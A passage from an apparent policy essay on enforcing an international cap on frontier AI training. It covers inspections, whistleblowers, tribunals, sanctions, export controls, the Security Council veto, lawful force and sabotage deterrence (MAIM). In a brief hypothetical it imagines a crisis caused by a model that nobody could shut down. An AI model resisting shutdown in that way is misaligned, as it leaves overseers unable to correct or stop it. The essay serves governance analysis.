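On-site inspections make the technical checks harder to fake. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the factory's records, look for unlisted cables, put seals on equipment and check whether a site's power supply is consistent with the chips declared there. They also need a right to visit undeclared sites, because a state would not declare a site it wanted to hide. The notice period for these visits has to be hours, because a state could truck away a few racks of servers in an afternoon.

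Engineers may notice a violation before any inspector does. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 people involved, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With ten people, it is 10%. Large projects are therefore much more likely to be reported, but as AI does more of the research, fewer people will have to know.

Some evidence suggests that staff would speak up. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But signing a public letter with a thousand colleagues is far safer than exposing a state secret. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear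 programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A Chinese engineer who reported a military project to foreign inspectors would probably be punished at least as severely.

A treaty could oblige each party to protect people who report violations and to let them contact the inspectors directly. It could also promise these informants and their families asylum and money. A party could still easily break its duty to protect informants by prosecuting them for a different offence.

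### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector who learned how a frontier developer trains its models could save a competitor years of work. One company's datasets, or a few pages on its training methods, might be worth more than a shipment of chips.

Companies already worry about revealing sensitive information, even with evaluators from their own country. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rested on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and a treaty could usefully include the same rule. But readers still have to trust METR about evidence they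 can't see, and Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American organisation on the same terms.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its safeguards keep states without nuclear weapons from diverting nuclear material to make them. Each state reports how much material it holds, and inspectors check those reports with their own measurements, seals and cameras. The agency aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium within about a month if the plutonium is in a form that could quickly be made into a bomb. A 1,000-chip cluster also takes about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, so yearly visits to AI data centres would be far too infrequent.

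Inspectors can check compliance without learning industrial secrets. Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, are among the most sensitive civilian technologies. In the early 1980s, six countries worked out rules with the IAEA that let inspectors enter centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. Inspectors need to know whether a plant is making weapons-grade uranium, and they can find that out without knowing how a centrifuge works. In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and the IAEA eventually accepted a partial view.

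Compute is AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material, and a model's weights and training methods are like centrifuge designs. Inspectors can check a compute limit mostly from the outside, by counting chips, hours and electricity. They would need to read training data and code to check a perplexity limit, and to use the model to check a capability limit. The measures that track danger best therefore also reveal the most to inspectors about the model and how it was trained.

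Neutral equipment could reduce the exposure. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed devices to measure a nuclear warhead's plutonium and show inspectors only a green or red light. Similarly, a sealed computer could repeat part of a training run and report only whether it matched the declaration. The two governments never used the warhead devices in actual inspections. One difficulty was that each side had to be sure the other had not tampered with the device, and an AI version would be far more complex.

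The IAEA also failed seriously in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites. Some of the secret work took place at a nuclear complex they were visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives it wider access, including to some undeclared places, but states have to accept the protocol separately. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, choose which of their facilities the agency may inspect. Neither the United States nor China has ever accepted the kind of IAEA inspection that a cap on frontier AI would need.

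### Rival inspectors or a multinational team

American and Chinese inspectors would each have a strong reason to look hard for cheating, but also reasons to steal secrets and exaggerate what they found. If Washington accused Beijing of hiding a computing cluster and Beijing denied it, other countries would have only the word of two interested parties.

Inspectors from several states could settle some of those disputes. In March 2003 the IAEA's chief inspector told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were fakes. These findings were correct and contradicted American and British intelligence. The United States and its allies still invaded two weeks later, so a great power may ignore inspectors even when they are right.

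A multinational team isn't automatically neutral either. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The UN then replaced the inspection body with one that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI inspectorate would need to do the same, and to bar its inspectors from going straight to work for a developer afterwards. It would also struggle to hire, because people who understand frontier training well enough to spot cheating can earn much more at the companies they would be inspecting.

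Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, combine bilateral and international inspections. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants, while the IAEA also checks both countries. This lets each country check the other directly and gives outsiders an independent source of information. Scher and colleagues propose a partly similar arrangement, with a technical body that coordinates verification and separate checks by the United States and China.

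Adding inspectors from countries such as Singapore, Switzerland or Kenya would give countries other than the United States and China a reason to believe the results. It would probably do less to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other, since each would still rely mainly on what its own people had seen. Every additional nationality also adds another way for secrets to leak, so a small permanent staff would be safer than a rotating team from all the members. The multinational staff could count chips and visit sites everywhere, while the repeated computations could be left to sealed equipment that the American and Chinese teams had both examined.

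## What can be done when a powerful state refuses or cheats

No court or police force can make the United States or China stop a training run. Other states can take a breach to a tribunal, withdraw benefits, cut off supplies or impose sanctions. These methods have sometimes changed a great power's trade policy, but they are much less likely to work when its government thinks national security is at stake. Sabotage or a military strike could stop a project, but might start a war.

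A state that never joined a treaty breaks no law by exceeding the treaty's cap on training, so other governments have fewer lawful ways to respond to it than to a member that cheats.

### Taking the case to a tribunal

Any party to a treaty can bring a case under its disputes clause. This costs far less than sanctions, but it is slow, and a great power can ignore the judgment. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal ruling on a case brought by the Philippines rejected China's claim to historic rights over much of the South China Sea. China took no part in the case and called the ruling void.

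Trade cases have gone better. In 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. They won in 2014, and China scrapped its export quotas in January 2015. China gave up little by complying, because its exports had been below the quotas for several years. If it had refused, it would have faced lawful retaliation.

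Even that success took almost three years, far longer than a training run. An AI treaty would need a standing panel that could settle the facts within days. A great power can also disable a tribunal without leaving the treaty. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

### Suspending duties and benefits

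Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties suspend a treaty when another party commits a serious enough breach. The injured side of a bilateral treaty can do this alone, while the other parties to a multilateral treaty can do it by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run far above the treaty's cap would probably meet that test.

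Suspending a cap lets more developers race, so a treaty needs benefits that members can withdraw without lifting the cap, such as access to chips, shared test results or help against cyberattacks. These would matter to most middle powers but much less to the United States, which already has nearly all of them.

Countermeasures, such as withholding something owed under a trade or aviation treaty, are a separate remedy, as a commentary published by the United Nations stresses. The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set the conditions:

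- The injured state must first ask the other to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered" and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It can't involve the threat or use of force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must end once the other state complies.

Under the same articles, a state normally counts as injured only if the duty was owed to it individually or the breach specially affects it. But if a breach radically changes the position of all the parties, each of them is injured and can respond. Negotiators could remove any doubt by writing into an AI treaty that exceeding the cap has this effect. For other breaches, such as a late incident report, Article 54 leaves open whether states that are not injured can also take countermeasures.

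None of this works against a state that never joined the agreement. Under Article 13, a state can't breach a duty that didn't bind it at the time. Members can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing export licences they never promised to grant.

Threats of retaliation have worked on the United States at least once. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. After the WTO ruled against them, the EU prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from states that mattered in the next election. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, a decision made easier because they had also hurt American companies that used steel. A president who thought a training run would decide the balance of power would need a much stronger reason to stop it.

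### Export controls and sanctions

A government can restrict its companies' exports without the approval of any international body. The chip supply chain makes export controls the strongest peaceful tool against most countries, including China. They are much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, though restrictions on sales by ASML and the South Korean memory makers could slow the supply of new ones. Suppliers lose sales under these controls, and the target can retaliate with whatever it controls.

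In 2025, China showed that restricting exports can put pressure on even the United States. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, and car factories in the United States and Europe ran short within weeks. In July, the United States let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip whose sale it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets. China announced much wider controls in October but, after Trump and Xi met, suspended them for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

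The Netherlands, a middle power, had a harder time that autumn. On 30 September 2025 its government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. China stopped exports of the company's chips from its Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world began to run out. The Dutch suspended the order on 19 November, after Beijing had started to let shipments through. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, so the case suggests that a state's leverage depends more on how quickly customers can replace a product than on how advanced it is.

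Members of an AI treaty would therefore have to expect a rare-earth embargo if they cut off China's chips for breaking a cap, and they would need stockpiles or other suppliers beforehand. Chip controls would still be of some use, but they would be a poor threat against minor breaches such as a late report, because members would hesitate to risk an embargo that could shut their own car factories.

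Broader sanctions have a mixed record. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of 204 episodes. The success rate was about half when the goal was a modest change of policy, and lower when it was to weaken the target's military. In 1997, Robert Pape had accepted only 5 of the 40 successes claimed in an earlier version of these figures, arguing that in many of the others the target had yielded to force or had not conceded at all.

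Russia is the largest recent test of sanctions. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and banned sales of many chips. Russia's economy shrank slightly that year and grew again in 2023, and Western chips kept reaching its weapons factories through other countries. China's economy is more than eight times as large as Russia's. A coalition could penalize China or the United States for cheating, but on this record it shouldn't count on stopping either.

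### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council has formal enforcement powers that an AI treaty lacks. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, it can order every member to cut trade and communications with a state, and can authorise military action if that fails. But a permanent member can veto sanctions or force even when it is the accused state, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and on local disputes under Article 52.

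Because the United States and China can veto UN Security Council resolutions, the Council can't punish either of them, and each can also protect its partners. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries set up a replacement, but it has no UN mandate.

Governments have looked for ways around the veto since the start of the nuclear age. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions. When it asked members to boycott South Africa in 1962, the country's main trading partners kept trading with it.

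The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto in the UN Security Council couldn't block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it.

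An AI treaty could copy the snapback, with penalties that begin automatically unless members vote to stop them. This would improve enforcement against smaller states. But the United States and China would have to agree in advance to let others trigger penalties against them, and the Iranian case shows that they could still ignore the result.

### American withdrawals and retaliation

Enforcement works poorly against a state that neither wants to stay in the system nor fears being outside it. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, a year after giving notice. When the country joined in 1948, Congress made paying its WHO dues a condition of leaving, but it left with about $260 million unpaid, and the WHO had no means of collecting the money. That month President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including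 the UN's framework convention on climate change. Chatham House argues that American withdrawals have weakened the existing institutions while China builds up parallel ones.

Washington has also tried to stop others from agreeing on rules. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a charge on ships' emissions. Before the vote to adopt it in October, the United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. American threats may not fully explain the result, since other oil producers also opposed the charge, but several governments changed position within six months.

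Single countries can give in much faster. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

The EU has resisted more, with uneven results. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes and regulations. The European Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September and X €120 million in December. The State Department responded later that month with a US entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped write the EU's technology rules. Over the same period the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash, industry pressure and worries about growth among the reasons for Europe's retreat from strict rules, but how much each contributed is unknown.

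Any coalition that penalised American developers would need to agree beforehand how to share the losses. The EU can do this better than a loose group of states because it sets tariffs for all 27 members, and no member can make a separate trade deal.

### Whether governments will wait for a crisis

Perhaps these tools matter less than the lack of any government willing to use them. In Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March, the argument is that binding coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible for now. It identifies four barriers:

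1. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, so it sees no reason to accept foreign limits. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods.
2. International institutions lack money, technical staff and powers of enforcement, and bodies that work by consensus tend to settle on the weakest text.
3. Companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and resist costly rules.
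4. Governments don't share the basic facts about what AI can do or how dangerous it is, so they would also dispute whether anyone had broken the rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may have to wait until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, after which states adopted two conventions by September, one on early notice of accidents and one on assistance. The first took effect in October. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. According to the paper, that response worked because all the major economies suffered at once, understood the cause and already had central banks and the G20 to act through.

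Past disasters give only partial support to the hope of a binding cap. After Chernobyl, states quickly agreed on a convention requiring notice of nuclear accidents, but a treaty on reactor safety took until 1994 and relies on states reviewing one another's reports. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attack hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to stronger national cyber agencies and helped clarify norms, but produced no treaty. After COVID-19, WHO members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, without the United States, and left the hardest part for a later annex. States have also acted before any disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there.

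An AI crisis might also hurt some countries more than others. If a Chinese model crippled American hospitals, Washington might blame Beijing and speed up its own AI development. If the first real crisis were a model that nobody could shut down, a treaty signed afterwards would come too late.

Events since March have made some of the paper out of date. It says that rivalry had brought talks on global AI governance "to a standstill", but by July all 193 UN members had met in Geneva to discuss the first report of the UN's scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That gives governments at least the beginnings of a shared set of facts. In August, the EU gained powers to demand information from developers. In the autumn, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Washington and Beijing set up their incident channel and other states signed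 the September and Paris calls.

The sequence fits the theory that incidents prompt governments to act, and shows that even a fairly small one can restart talks. But none of the autumn's texts is binding, so the paper's main claim stands. Its most useful advice is to prepare early by drafting treaty texts, agreeing on red lines and giving national testing institutes a formal role in emergencies. Political attention fades quickly after a crisis, and countries without a text or experts ready will probably have to accept someone else's rules. After the financial crisis, poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

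### AI research as an armed attack

The agreement proposed for middle powers goes beyond economic penalties. Its members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack", which would allow them to claim a right of self-defence. The UN Charter otherwise forbids them to use force against another state without the Security Council's approval.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model on one's own territory is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. According to the Law Gazette's summary of the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that giving rebels money or supplies does not necessarily qualify. A coalition can't lower this threshold for everyone by signing a treaty, because a treaty doesn't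 bind outsiders and the Charter overrides conflicting agreements. The law might change if many governments adopted the coalition's view over time, but a state that used force before then would be breaking the law as most governments understand it.

Many governments accept a right to strike first when an attack is about to happen. The classic test comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

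A training run that lasts months leaves time to deliberate, so it would not meet Webster's test for self-defence. By the time the danger did meet the test, the model might be finished and copied elsewhere. Britain and the United States read imminence more loosely and also ask whether a state would get another chance to act. Their reading would help the coalition's case, but it still requires that someone be planning an attack. If the fear is that a developer will lose control of its model, the danger is a possible accident and does not meet that requirement.

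The plea of necessity fits accidents better. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, a state may break a duty if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and most lawyers think necessity can never excuse an armed attack. At most, it might excuse a limited cyber operation that paused a training run.

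Earlier strikes on suspected weapons programmes offer some evidence on how other states would react to the bombing of a data centre, and on whether it would work. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Reactions to Israel's strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 were milder and more divided. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the Osirak attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. A government whose data centre had been bombed could likewise move its remaining chips to smaller, hidden sites.

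*Article XII* of a draft treaty against superintelligence has a similar clause with more safeguards. It allows cyber operations, chip seizures and strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. Except in emergencies, these must come after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The state that acts must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and a council reviews the action afterwards. The clause also applies to non-parties, where it has the same legal weakness.

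The clause is stronger against a party to the agreement, because a state can consent in advance to what others may do on its territory, though that consent may not last. Members of the African Union have accepted its right to intervene in cases of genocide and other grave crimes. But when the Union authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi in December 2015, Burundi's government said it would treat them as an invading force, and the Union dropped the plan within weeks. Overcoming resistance from the United States or China would be far harder.

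The clause could also damage the coalition that adopts it. A government might join an arrangement to share incident reports but refuse one that could drag it into a war with a nuclear power. Larger states could also borrow the argument that dangerous research justifies a strike. China, for example, could apply it to a laboratory in Taiwan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that great powers will threaten one another's AI projects anyway. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter such bids, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war.

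Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty to begin, but it relies on states that can carry out the threat of sabotage, mainly the United States, China and Russia. The middle-power clause relies on a legal claim shared by states that mostly lack that ability. Both treat the pursuit of superintelligence as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say it can be considered an act of war, and they expect norms to adapt as governments understand the danger. That expected change doesn't make sabotage lawful now.

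Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that deterrence depends on a rival knowing when to act. Governments can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms, and DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. A government could miss a breakthrough, or attack a new cloud service that it mistook for a bid to dominate. If each side also fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first.

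*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers could learn to defend themselves against hacking. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and they are a far more dangerous basis for peace than hacking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter at all, since a state that stops voluntarily loses its project just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let *W* be the value of winning, *q* the chance that rivals stop the project, and *K* what the racer loses if they do, beyond the project's expected gains. Racing pays if

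(1 − *q*) × *W* > *q* × *K*

If *W* is 50 and *K* is 10, rivals need more than an 83% chance of sabotaging the project successfully to deter the state. If sabotage also brought sanctions that raised *K* to 50, a chance just above 50% would be enough. Sabotage therefore deters best when other penalties come with it, which is an argument for combining it with an agreement.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They want governments to discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation and let each other verify what they are doing. They also think self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to respond. One critic, David Abecassis, fears it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the danger fairly, but a treaty would need most of the same measures that would make MAIM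 safer, such as inspections and shared red lines, so governments would still face hard negotiations under MAIM.

Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) recounts how Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain in March 2026. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a data centre can be a lawful target in war if it makes an effective contribution to military action. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that a data centre's civilian engineers could lose their legal protection from attack if they took a direct part in hostilities. But the same building may also host systems for a bank or hospital, so a strike meant to stop one training run could shut down services across a region and kill people who had nothing to do with it.

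### Two parties or many

More members help with some means of enforcement and make others more dangerous.

| Means | Between two parties | Among many parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Tribunal** | Only the rival can complain | More states can complain, but none can force a great power to comply |
| **Suspending duties** | Quick, but may end the whole agreement | The rest can continue, if the cheat's lead doesn't make them quit |
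| **Export controls** | Work only if one side supplies the other | Cover more suppliers, but one leak can undo them |
| **Sanctions** | The target can trade elsewhere | Harder to avoid, but members may drop out |
| **Security Council** | Either can use its veto | No better against a permanent member |
| **Sabotage** | One rival watching | More chance of stopping a project, and more false alarms |

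Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found in 2009 that sanctions by several states succeeded more often than sanctions by one. But Daniel Drezner found in 2000 that states tend to stop cooperating on sanctions unless an international organisation supports the effort, because they are tempted to resume trading with the target. A coalition sanctioning a state that cheats on an AI agreement would therefore need a permanent body to coordinate penalties and compensate the members that lose most.

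The risk of mistaken sabotage grows with the number of rivals willing to attempt it. If each rival independently has a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous project and a 2% chance each year of attacking a harmless one by mistake, ten rivals together have a 97% chance of stopping the dangerous project. But the yearly chance of a mistaken attack rises to 18%. A multilateral agreement that allowed force should therefore require a joint decision, even though this would make the threat slower and less certain. Economic penalties are safer to leave to individual members, because members can lift a mistaken embargo.

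The balance may also shift. Chatham House (2026) finds that more countries are developing their own AI capabilities and chokepoints, which would give a future coalition more to withhold. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.
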